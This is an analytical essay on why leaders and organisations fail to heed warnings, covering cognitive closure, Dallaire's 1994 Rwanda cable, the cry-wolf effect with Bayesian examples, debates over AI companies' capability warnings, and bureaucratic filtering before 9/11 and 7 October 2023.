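### Minds already made up

The main alternative explanation is that people reason badly about warnings. A leader who believes that the enemy will not attack tends to interpret new evidence to fit that belief, for example by assuming that troops at the border are there for an exercise. Many people also prefer to leave things as they are, partly because they feel more at fault for harm that follows from acting than for harm that follows from doing nothing. In the cost-loss model, the first habit lowers the estimate of *p*, and the second makes *C* seem higher than it is.

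Nearly everyone has these habits, so they cannot easily explain why one leader heeds a warning that another dismisses. In *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott look to personality for an explanation. Their main idea is the need for cognitive closure, the wish to end uncertainty with a definite answer. People with a strong need for closure settle on an answer early and keep it even when contrary evidence arrives. Bar-Joseph and McDermott think narcissism makes this worse, because narcissists take criticism badly and distrust other people. Jervis, Dahl and colleagues debate the book with them in *Roundtable 10-15* (2018).

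Leaders' responses to intelligence can be compared across pairs of episodes within the same war. Stalin rejected repeated warnings of the German invasion of June 1941, but that autumn he accepted intelligence that Japan did not intend to attack Siberia, and moved troops west to defend Moscow. In 1950, American leaders failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South, and a few months later General Douglas MacArthur dismissed signs that China was about to intervene. When American troops captured Chinese soldiers, MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, insisted that they were North Koreans. When he could no longer defend that claim, he called them volunteers.

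The last pair of cases comes from the Yom Kippur War. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had avoided activating a secret "special means of collection" in Egypt, but he encouraged the prime minister to rely on it. Six days into the war, Israel's leaders listened to a warning of a new Egyptian offensive and were ready for it.

Bar-Joseph's best argument is that people with similar information disagreed. General Georgy Zhukov faced much the same mixture of signals and noise as Stalin, and Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat much the same as Zeira, yet the two men in each pair reached very different conclusions, which noise alone can't explain. But these men differed in more than personality. Zeira had already told the government that war was unlikely, so changing his mind may have been harder for him than for Ben-Porat.

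Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, asks what evidence would count against the theory. Bar-Joseph and McDermott attribute Stalin's disbelief in June to paranoia about a British trick, but they need a separate explanation for why he wasn't paranoid about Hitler. They attribute his open mind in October to a fear of being wrong again. Rovner points out that if Stalin had blundered before Moscow too, they could have blamed his narcissism. Dahl complains that the evidence that Stalin learned from June is largely that he listened in October. This is fair, though Dahl's own idea of receptivity has much the same problem.

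The theory would be easier to test if it predicted when a given leader is likely to become closed-minded. According to *The Need for Closure*, a University of Maryland page about this research, time pressure and fatigue may make people closed-minded. Historians could therefore check whether the same person dismissed more warnings when tired or rushed, without having to judge that person's character from old files.

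### Telling incentives from closed minds

Incentives and a closed mind can both explain inaction, so we can't tell from a leader's inaction alone which explanation is right. It helps to know what the leader believed. If a warning puts the danger at 20 percent, a leader who ignores it because of incentives should privately believe about the same, and may quietly take a few minor precautions. A leader with a closed mind will think the danger is much lower and see no need for precautions.

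The explanations also differ on how people respond to changed circumstances. A person who follows incentives will act once the evidence crosses their threshold, or once they would bear more of the loss. A person with a closed mind will be slow to respond to either change. Replacing the decision-maker should change little if incentives are to blame, but a good deal if the cause is a closed mind, as Bar-Joseph and McDermott argue.

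By this reasoning, Stalin's case supports a psychological explanation. A German invasion threatened his army, his rule and possibly his life, so he had about as much to lose as anyone could, yet he would not believe it was coming. However, he also had a reason to avoid provoking Germany, because he wanted to delay war until he had modernized his forces.

The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns against explaining behavior by fixed traits alone, because predictions improve markedly when one also considers rewards and punishments. Its example is the Israeli military before the Yom Kippur War, which relied on stereotypes about Arab armies and underestimated the pressures on Egypt's president to attack. Scholars can also give too much weight to personality when they study leaders.

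In practice, wishful thinking and ordinary errors of reasoning mix. People find it easier to believe that a danger is small when acting on it would require a large sacrifice. McDermott thinks the brain does not keep the two causes apart. If so, historians will often be unable to separate them either.

### Dallaire's cable from Rwanda

Rwanda in 1994 is a useful test because much of the correspondence survives. In August 1993, the Hutu-led government signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a Tutsi-led rebel army. The United Nations sent a small peacekeeping force under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, to help the two sides carry out the agreement. In April 1994, Hutu extremists began a genocide, killing about 800,000 people in some 100 days.

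Three months before that, on 11 January, Dallaire cabled New York about an informant, a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. According to the cable, *Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994), the man had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and suspected that this was for their extermination. He said that his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes, and he described a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to reveal a cache of at least 135 weapons in return for protection for himself and his family.

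Dallaire said he intended to act within 36 hours and asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant. He admitted some doubts about the man's sudden change of heart and did not rule out a trap.

The 1999 United Nations inquiry traced who saw the cable. Dallaire had addressed it to Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser. It also reached Kofi Annan, then the head of peacekeeping; his deputy, Iqbal Riza; and Hedi Annabi, who ran the department's Africa section. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali's office had a copy, but he said he did not see it until later.

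UN headquarters replied the same evening, telling the mission to take no action until it had clear guidance. Dallaire's civilian superior, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, answered that Rwanda's prime minister designate had complete confidence in the informant, who had to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Annan's department then refused to allow the raid, saying it went beyond the force's mandate. It told the two men to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors and then take the matter to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose party ran the militia. The department's overriding concern was to avoid anything that might lead to "the use of force and unanticipated repercussions".

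Habyarimana denied all knowledge and promised to investigate, but never reported back. The president of his party reportedly responded by speeding up the distribution of weapons.

### Why New York said no

Accounts disagree about the reason for this answer. An encyclopedia entry, *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, blames headquarters for suppressing the cable. It reports that Annan and Riza at first did not recall the cable, and later said they had received too much information to realize its significance. Overload is a weak explanation, because their department answered the cable within hours and again the next day.

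Doubts about the source are a more serious possibility. Dobbs (2014), writing for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that the informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, had misled the peacekeepers on some points and exaggerated his own importance. His bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons for profit, and Belgium's military intelligence analyst for Rwanda distrusted him as a deserter who might want money or asylum. Judges at the international tribunal for Rwanda later accepted that the army had armed and trained the militia, but doubted that the purpose at the time was extermination. The army might have been preparing for another war with the RPF.

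The peacekeepers were able to check the weapons, however, and they did. On 12 January Turatsinze showed one of them about 50 automatic rifles at the party's headquarters. The next evening he took them to three more stores, one of which held over 100. On 2 February Booh-Booh told UN headquarters in New York that he had more and more confirmed information about stockpiling, and asked for permission to go after the weapons. Headquarters replied the next day that the force "cannot take an active role". By then, doubts about one informant can hardly have been the main obstacle.

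New York's stated reasons mostly concerned the risks of acting. In its second reply, it allowed that the informant might be absolutely reliable and still refused the raid. American soldiers had died in Somalia the previous autumn, and according to Dobbs the United States and other powers on the Security Council pressed Annan's department every day not to risk another such disaster. The UN would have to answer for any peacekeepers killed in a failed raid, while most of the dead would be Rwandans if the militia carried out its plans. For the people deciding, *C* was high and *s* was low, and they took only the low-risk steps.

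The UN inquiry blames a lack of resources and political will, and in this case there is evidence for that besides the inaction itself. The Secretary-General had proposed that the force help recover illegal weapons, but the Security Council left this out of the mandate on 5 October 1993. That was three months before the cable, so the Council's reluctance cannot have come from doubts about Turatsinze.

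Belgium's position also fits. It had more to lose than other Western governments because the militia planned to kill Belgian soldiers in Kigali. Later that winter its foreign minister wrote to the Secretary-General in favor of a stronger mandate, though Belgium's own intelligence service had doubted the informant. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers killed Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium pulled out its troops soon afterwards.

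Existing beliefs probably played a part too. UN officials saw the militia mainly as a danger to the peace agreement they had come to support. They told Dallaire and Booh-Booh to assume that Habyarimana was unaware of the militia's activities, and three days after the cable Boutros-Ghali assured Habyarimana that the UN trusted his leadership. The previous August, a UN investigator had reported that attackers were singling out Tutsi for their ethnicity, and had raised the question of genocide. The key officials seem largely to have ignored the report. As late as 2 March, even Dallaire discounted suggestions that recent killings in Kigali had an ethnic motive.

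Blaming one leader's personality is much harder here. Annan's department turned down repeated requests over several weeks, under pressure from governments that did not want the risk either, and a less stubborn official in Riza's position would have faced the same Security Council.

A raid to seize rifles might have averted only a small share of the harm, because most of the killers used machetes and other simple weapons. That would have been a defensible reason to refuse, but it does not appear in the replies that the inquiry quotes.

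The incentive explanation is weakest in accounting for the refusal to protect Turatsinze. Sheltering one family would have been a small step compared with a raid, and might have brought in much better information. When peacekeepers asked for the lists of Tutsi that he claimed to have compiled, he would reply, "Where is my security?" He never showed them the lists, and he disappeared soon after a last meeting on 10 February. Officials who were unsure how much to believe, and afraid of a serious mistake, had good reason to keep him talking.

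## Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The officials in New York doubted an informant they had only just heard of. Many decision-makers have more evidence about a source, because it has warned them before and nothing happened. The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. In the fable, the villagers stay at home when the wolf finally comes because the boy has tricked them before, and they lose their sheep. But his tricks were evidence that his warnings were unreliable, so it is not obvious that the villagers reasoned badly.

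### What a false alarm should teach

Suppose attacks come on 5 percent of occasions, and an analyst warns before 90 percent of real attacks but also on 20 percent of quiet occasions. In 1,000 occasions there will be 50 attacks, 45 of them with a warning. There will also be 950 quiet occasions, and the analyst will give a false alarm on 190 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a particular warning is real:

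0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.045 / 0.235 ≈ 19 percent.

If the analyst halves the false-alarm rate to 10 percent and still catches as many attacks, the chance that a warning is correct rises to 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32 percent.

A minister who thought the rate was 10 percent, and learns from experience that it is 20 percent, should therefore lower the estimate from 32 to 19 percent. Whether the minister should also stop responding depends on the action threshold. In the earlier example of the delayed project, the threshold was 10 percent for everyone taken together. Both estimates are above that, so a minister with that threshold should trust the analyst less but still act on every warning. With a threshold of 25 percent, the update would be a good reason to stop.

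If the minister already knew that about 20 percent of this analyst's warnings were correct, another false alarm should change the minister's trust in the analyst very little. At that rate, the first three warnings will all be false more than half the time, so three false alarms in a row give the minister little reason to stop listening.

The decision-maker in that example bore only a quarter of the loss and had a private threshold of 40 percent. Halving the false alarms raises the probability of an attack after a warning from 19 to 32 percent, which is still too low for the decision-maker to act. To reach the threshold, the analyst would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 7 percent. Catching every attack would raise the probability only from 19 to 21 percent. A second warning from a source with the same record would raise it to about 52 percent, but only if the two sources make their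 mistakes independently. Two agencies reading the same intercepts do not.

### Shocks, alarms and salted roads

In *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz (1984) studied the effect of false alarms in a series of laboratory experiments. In the basic experiment, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again to see whether they were less afraid. They were, and the effect was fairly strong and reliable. He then varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and whether people could protect themselves. These experiments are good evidence that a cancelled threat makes the next one less frightening. But less fear need not mean less action, because a minister can be calm about a warning and still act on it.

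*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) tested how 138 students responded to unreliable alarms. People in such experiments tend towards "probability matching", responding to about the share of alarms they think are real. This can reduce responses far more than the alarm's record justifies. If 19 percent of alarms are real, and responding is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above 10 percent, people should respond to every alarm. Someone who responds to only 19 percent, with no way of telling which are real, will ignore about four in five real attacks.

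*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which people decided when to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the task in detail. For each of 60 winter nights, 354 students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to pay $1,000 of imaginary money for salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting was worth the cost when the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Most participants also got advice from a computer aid, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salt. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing.

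When the aid recommended salt at a 10 percent chance of freezing instead of 20 percent, it gave 38 false alarms instead of 29, and people followed its advice less. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as saying they knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They called the effect they found moderate. But all the extra recommendations came on nights when the chance of freezing was below 20 percent and salting wasn't worth the money. People were right to refuse the aid's advice on those nights, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate an unreasonable loss of trust from a reasonable dislike of bad advice.

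Raising the aid's threshold from a 20 to a 30 percent chance of freezing cut false alarms from 29 to 18 but did not significantly change compliance with its advice. Telling people the probability of freezing worked better, improving both their decisions and their compliance at the 20 percent threshold.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so a large cry-wolf effect should show up there. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used a regression to hold constant other influences, including the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that are false) was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They did not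 observe how people responded to the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may also differ in some way the regression missed.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in the southeastern states in 2016, with about 4,160 respondents, and matched the answers to the tornado warning record of each respondent's county. On average, 87 percent of a county's warnings had been false. Respondents put the figure at about 39 percent, and their guesses did not correlate with the real ratio where they lived. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking shelter or otherwise acting on a warning. Those who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling.

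After a false alarm, 58 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it. People mostly felt relief and gratitude, with no measurable rise in anger.

These surveys rely on memory and on what people say they would do. False alarm rates also varied little between respondents' counties. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and hardly anyone lived where warnings were usually right. If complacency sets in once half of all warnings are false, comparing counties with false alarm rates of 80 and 100 percent will not detect it. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that each additional false alarm makes people a little less likely to heed warnings.

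### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Breznitz measured fear, LeClerc and Joslyn measured choices in a game, Lim and colleagues measured reported behavior, and Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. But this doesn't explain every disagreement. In a 2015 survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, Trainor and colleagues also asked about protective action and found less of it in counties with more false alarms. Yet people in those counties did not think false alarms were any more common. Either false alarms made people less likely to take protective action without their noticing how many there were, or something else about those counties explains both the false alarms and the lower rate of protective action.

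People also have to recognize a false alarm before they can learn from it. In the salting game, players saw the temperature after every decision, so they could easily tell when they had wasted $1,000. A family that hears a tornado siren may never learn whether a tornado touched down in the next valley. Trainor and colleagues found that some people counted a tornado that changed direction as a near miss, and others had no concept of a false alarm. The National Weather Service would count a warning as false if the tornado struck somewhere other than predicted, but a resident might well conclude that the warning was right.

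How disruptive it is to respond also matters. Standing in a bathroom for half an hour takes little effort and might save one's life, so even a small chance of danger justifies it, and a warning that is usually wrong is still worth heeding. False alarms may matter more for hurricanes, because evacuating can mean days away from home. In field research that LeClerc cites, some residents gave earlier false alarms as a reason for staying, but most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would leave again.

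Ministers and executives are more like the students salting roads than the families sheltering from tornadoes. They usually find out what happened and remember what the last response cost, and the same few people deal with the same source repeatedly. The cry-wolf effect is therefore more plausible for them than the tornado surveys suggest, though none of these experiments studied ministers or executives.

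### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt was preparing to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The defense minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered the army to prepare anyway. No attack came. In October Zeira again thought war unlikely, and this time Israel did not start calling up its reserves in earnest until the morning of the attack.

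This looks like a typical case of the cry-wolf effect, and Dayan seems to have thought so too. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that when Dayan was asked why he had not mobilized, he answered that Sadat had made him do it twice already, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. The story calls for some caution because it comes from Sadat, who had fooled Dayan.

Fatigue cannot explain Zeira's assessment, however, because he already thought war unlikely before the spring alert. His confidence came from "the Concept", the checklist of weapons that Egypt supposedly needed before going to war. The expense of a call-up doesn't explain his assessment either, because his job was to estimate the danger, and he put it very low.

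The spring alert may have made the others trust Zeira more. They had overruled him in May, and he had turned out to be right. By October it was harder for Elazar to overrule him again. If so, the false alarm did harm by leading his colleagues to give too much weight to a sceptic's one success. One quiet spring does little to show whether an analyst is good or just stubborn, since the Foreign Office researcher who predicted peace every year was nearly always right too.

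The expense and political risk of acting mattered more at the end. In the early hours of 6 October, a well-placed Egyptian source told the Israelis that war would begin that day. They believed the warning and acted within hours, despite past alarms. But Dayan and Elazar then argued about how many reservists to call up, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to strike first, partly for fear that the Americans would blame Israel for the war. Most of the delay before that morning came from the fixed belief about Egypt. The spring alert probably strengthened that belief, and mobilization costs made it more convenient to hold.

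An enemy, unlike a tornado, can also create false alarms on purpose. Breznitz distinguishes "naive" dangers from "cynical" ones, which can exploit the false alarm effect. Egypt repeatedly called up and released reservists in 1973. Israel spent money whenever it responded, but if it stayed calm and no attack followed, it had more reason to stay calm the next time.

### Ukraine in 2022

From late 2021, American and British intelligence warned that Russia was preparing a major invasion of Ukraine. Ikani lists the invasion of February 2022 as a strategic surprise only "to some actors". The French and German governments were among those that had doubted the warnings, partly because the United States had gone to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. France and Germany had opposed that war.

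Some distrust was reasonable, because a country that has been badly wrong about one enemy's weapons may be wrong about another's plans. But the British had made much the same mistake over Iraq and still believed the warning about Ukraine, so memories of Iraq can't fully explain why some other governments doubted it.

Less than two weeks into the war, General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, gave *Le Monde* a different explanation. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive for Russia, and that Russia had other options. The French were right about the expense, but Putin invaded anyway. Much like Israel in 1973, they had misjudged how an opponent would reason. Grønning and Stenslie note in their KCSI essay that France's military intelligence chief lost his post after the invasion.

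A more relevant false alarm had come in the spring of 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and Western governments grew alarmed, but no invasion followed. Anyone who remembered that spring had some reason to see the next build-up as another bluff. Germany also had reason to hope it was one, because it depended on Russian gas and early sanctions would have been expensive.

The American mistake about Iraq's weapons also gave allies reason to doubt only part of the warning about Ukraine. In 2003 hardly anyone outside Iraq could check whether the weapons existed, but in the winter of 2021–22 commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops, so the allies did not have to take Washington's word that they were there. Whether Putin would use them remained in dispute. A poor American record on hidden intentions was a reason to discount the judgement that he would, but a sensible government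 could have discounted it and still prepared for an invasion in case the Americans were right.

### The charge against AI developers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards. It published only a small version at first, saying people might use the full model to mass-produce misleading news stories, spam or fake posts. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

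The warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. From November, anyone could use the full model, and the feared surge in fake text did not follow. But OpenAI had hedged its warning and called the staged release an experiment. The broader concern was more justified. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported several covert influence campaigns that used its later models to write posts and articles.

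Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies and organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing".

The suspicion behind the phrase is reasonable. A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also calling it capable, which helps to sell it. If a company would give the warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, then by Bayes' rule the warning provides no information, and a 5 percent chance of harm remains 5 percent afterward. GPT-2 adds to the suspicion, since several of Anthropic's founders were working at OpenAI in 2019. But Altman runs a competitor and had his own reasons to play down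 the announcement.

Anthropic's best reply is that other people could check much of the evidence. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said that a single release of its Firefox browser that month fixed 271 flaws the model had found. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

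Mozilla's repairs support the warning about Mythos Preview, because a company can exaggerate a danger in an announcement but can't easily persuade Mozilla to fix flaws that don't exist. The warning about GPT-2 had no comparable support, because it was mainly a guess about how strangers would use the model. The evidence doesn't show how much damage attackers would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, or whether defenders would have patched their systems in time. Altman may be right that the warning was good marketing, which gives outsiders a reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

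### The cost of fewer false alarms

Warners could raise fewer false alarms by keeping quiet until they are more certain, but they would usually also fail to warn of more real dangers. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), a paper on automated alarms, explains this tradeoff. Designers adjust how much evidence sets off an alarm, and a setting that reduces false alarms usually increases missed dangers. Most designers choose a sensitive setting because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

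The salting experiment shows the trade-off in numbers. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The last column includes both salt and penalties for someone who always followed the aid's advice.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20 percent | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 |
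| 30 percent | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40 percent | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 |

The most cautious setting cost only slightly more than the best one. The setting with the fewest false alarms missed most of the freezing nights and cost by far the most. People said they trusted the aid more at that setting than at the most cautious one, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

The same trade-off affects the earlier Bayes example. Suppose the analyst halves false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but catches only 70 percent of attacks instead of 90. Warnings are now right about 27 percent of the time, up from 19, but the analyst misses three attacks in ten instead of one. A decision-maker who acts when the chance of attack is at least 10 percent would have acted on the old warnings anyway and is now worse off, while one who requires 40 percent still does nothing.

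Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice of tornadoes did about equal harm, so the National Weather Service could not save lives by trading one for the other. Lim and colleagues found little sign of complacency and advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since neither group suggests that forecasters should warn much less.

More informative warnings avoid some of this trade-off. Tests that distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Safety staff can also state a probability, as in the salting experiment, and let executives compare it with the cost of a delay. An executive who was told "one chance in five" has less reason to feel misled when nothing happens, or to dismiss the next warning.

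## How bureaucratic politics stops or weakens a warning

In a large organization, a warning usually starts with someone junior and passes through several people on its way to an executive. Any of them may hold it back or tone it down, so the executive may never get to weigh an estimate such as "one chance in five."

In bureaucratic politics, units with different interests bargain, and the result becomes the organization's decision. The idea owes most to Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. Scholars had usually explained a government's behavior as if the government were one person choosing the best option. Allison added two other explanations. In one, a government does what its departments' standard procedures equip it to do. In the other, officials want different things, and policy results from their bargaining. Allison and Morton Halperin combined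 the two in *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), treating procedures as limits within which officials bargain. The school's slogan, "where you stand depends upon where you sit", means that an official's position on an issue depends on the office they hold.

In bureaucratic politics, the organization delays, softens or stops a warning before anyone with authority weighs it. A decision-maker who discounts a warning, by contrast, has received it, as UN headquarters received Dallaire's cable from Rwanda. The distinction is less clear in the middle of a hierarchy. A colonel who drops a sergeant's warning because he thinks it is silly has discounted it, but he has also kept it from reaching the general.

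### On the way up

The sociologist Harold Wilensky, in *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), traced many failures of information to hierarchy, specialization and centralization. Hierarchy creates veto points, where one person can stop a message. Suppose five people in turn must pass a warning on, and each independently does so four times out of five. The warning will reach the top only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though nobody in the chain is especially obstructive. If the five think alike, more warnings will get through, because a warning that convinces the first person will probably convince the rest. But the first person may stop any warning that contradicts what they all believe.

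Hierarchy makes people reluctant to pass on bad news, because their promotion depends on the person who has to hear it. Specialization encourages rivalry between units, which gives a unit a reason to keep what it knows from the others, and it can use secrecy rules as an acceptable excuse. A senior American intelligence official told the political scientist Amy Zegart that "no one's career is ever ruined by being too restrictive about classified information".

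Wording suffers too. Each level shortens what it receives, and "they are ready to attack" can become "they are improving their capabilities" without anyone lying. (Analysts who bend their own conclusions to please a leader are doing something different, which scholars call politicization.)

Even a warning that gets past these obstacles may reach someone who thinks acting on it is another person's job. A former intelligence officer writing in The Cipher Brief argues that no office in government or large companies has the authority to turn warnings into preventive action, and wants a named person to be responsible for doing so. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book *Warnings*, reviewed by Garber (2017), also includes "diffusion of responsibility" among the 24 factors in its guide to neglected warnings.

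Some of this filtering is necessary. In the years before 2001, American listening posts took in about 200 million messages and other signals each working day. Sending everything to the top would produce Wilensky's third problem, centralization, in which a few overloaded people decide matters they know little about. To call a stopped warning a failure, one therefore has to show that somebody stopped it for a bad reason, or that nobody was in a position to judge it properly.

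### The 23 missed opportunities before 11 September

Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, counts 23 occasions when the CIA (11) or the FBI (12) might have disrupted the September 11 plot, and both agencies missed every one. She blames the agencies' structure, their culture and the behavior they rewarded more than individuals.

In January 2000, the CIA watched an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It knew the full name of one participant, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had a US visa. When he and two others flew to Bangkok, the CIA lost them. Each field office covered a territory rather than particular suspects, so nobody was responsible for handing over the surveillance. Five days later, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit still believed the men were under surveillance in Malaysia, and told his superiors so.

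The CIA also did not routinely put terrorists on the State Department's watch list. It listed al-Mihdhar only on 23 August 2001, 19 days before he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. By then he and another hijacker from the Malaysia meeting had lived in San Diego under their own names, and the other man was in the telephone directory. In June 2001 a CIA analyst had shown al-Mihdhar's photograph to FBI agents in New York. One of them asked why the CIA had been following him and got no answer.

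Most of these episodes involve signals that nobody turned into a warning. The clearest warning came from Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix. On 10 July 2001, he wrote to six officials at headquarters and two agents in New York that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. He recommended contacting the schools and telling other intelligence agencies. His memo reached one other field office, in Portland, but no managers at headquarters and no other agencies.

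A month later, the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student in Minnesota. The news reached George Tenet, the CIA director, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but never reached senior officials in the FBI's own Counterterrorism Division. Tenet took no action because he considered it an FBI case.

Much of this is routine, Allison's second explanation, and involves little bargaining. Bargaining better explains why the routines survived. Between 1991 and 2001, a dozen major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government carried out 35 and took no action on 268. Bills to reorganize the agencies failed in 1992 and 1996 after opposition from the Defense Department and its allies in Congress, who could stop a bill by defeating it in any one committee or chamber.

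Zegart has a good reply to the objection that this is hindsight. She describes the Malaysia meeting as a signal that was "found and then lost", because the CIA had already singled it out and thought it important enough to brief the heads of both agencies before losing track of it.

The number of missed chances is weaker evidence. The CIA missed all 11 of its chances, which Zegart takes as a sign that something fundamental was broken, but if an agency had used one of these chances to stop the plot, there would be no list. The entries also overlap, because several of the FBI's 12 involve the Phoenix memo.

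Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism chief, blames leadership instead. In December 1999, officials met daily about possible attacks around the millennium, and Clarke thinks similar meetings in 2001 would have brought out what the FBI knew. Zegart answers that the main success of the millennium period was due to Diana Dean, a customs inspector under no special alert who stopped a nervous driver with explosives in his car. The meetings therefore did not cause that arrest, but similar ones might still have helped in 2001, when the FBI already had the Phoenix memo in its files.

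### How far the warnings about Hamas travelled

Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 followed a plan that Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". Israeli intelligence found an early, sketchy version in 2018, and someone brought it to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention, according to Ynetnews' *IDF dismissed repeated warnings, missed chances to prevent Oct. 7 massacre*. In May 2022, military intelligence obtained a detailed version. In July 2023, an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas had rehearsed occupying a kibbutz and overrunning a base. The Jerusalem Post reported that the fighters used the same Quran quotation as the one at the top of the plan.

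Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, whom reports call V, emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior intelligence officers that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

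The warnings therefore reached senior intelligence officers, but apparently not the head of the armed forces. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, says he learned of the plan only toward the end of October, after the war had begun. Nobody had mentioned it when he visited Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, in January 2023. Nobody briefed Shlomi Binder, the head of the Operations Division, either. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan* reports that he knew only of a scenario with at most two small incursions and 70 attackers.

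The wording had softened as the warning was passed on. A Southern Command summary from November 2022 gave a large above-ground attack one page out of about 60, and called it a "raid" instead of an "invasion". Some senior officers who reviewed Hamas's plan in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018. People familiar with the later inquiry think commanders might have asked for more troops if they had known Hamas had worked on the plan for five years. This is the best evidence that the organization itself did harm, because those officers never had the chance to consider the plan's age.

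Discounting explains much of the rest. Most senior officers who discussed the plan took it as Hamas's guide to building up its forces, and only two or three junior soldiers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. Hanauer and Connell say that a rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from female analysts and border sentries. Such a hierarchy would have made V's warnings easier to drop, but Halevi might well have dismissed them too. He had previously run both military intelligence and Southern Command, where confidence that Hamas was deterred was high.

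Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) report in *October 7* that at least five signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command on the last night before the attack. Dozens of SIM cards came on across Gaza, rocket units moved, anti-tank units changed position, senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously, and Hamas's military chief entered an emergency shelter. Officers found a separate explanation for each. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 percent and that each sign was twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One sign would raise the chance to only 2 percent, but five independent signs would raise it to about 24 percent. Real signs are rarely independent, since an exercise could produce several at once. Even so, judging each sign separately discards most of the information they provide together.

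Binder heard of unusual activity at 2:30 a.m., five hours after the intelligence services first noticed it. The reports did not sound urgent, so he scheduled a General Staff meeting for 8:30, but Hamas attacked at about 6:30.

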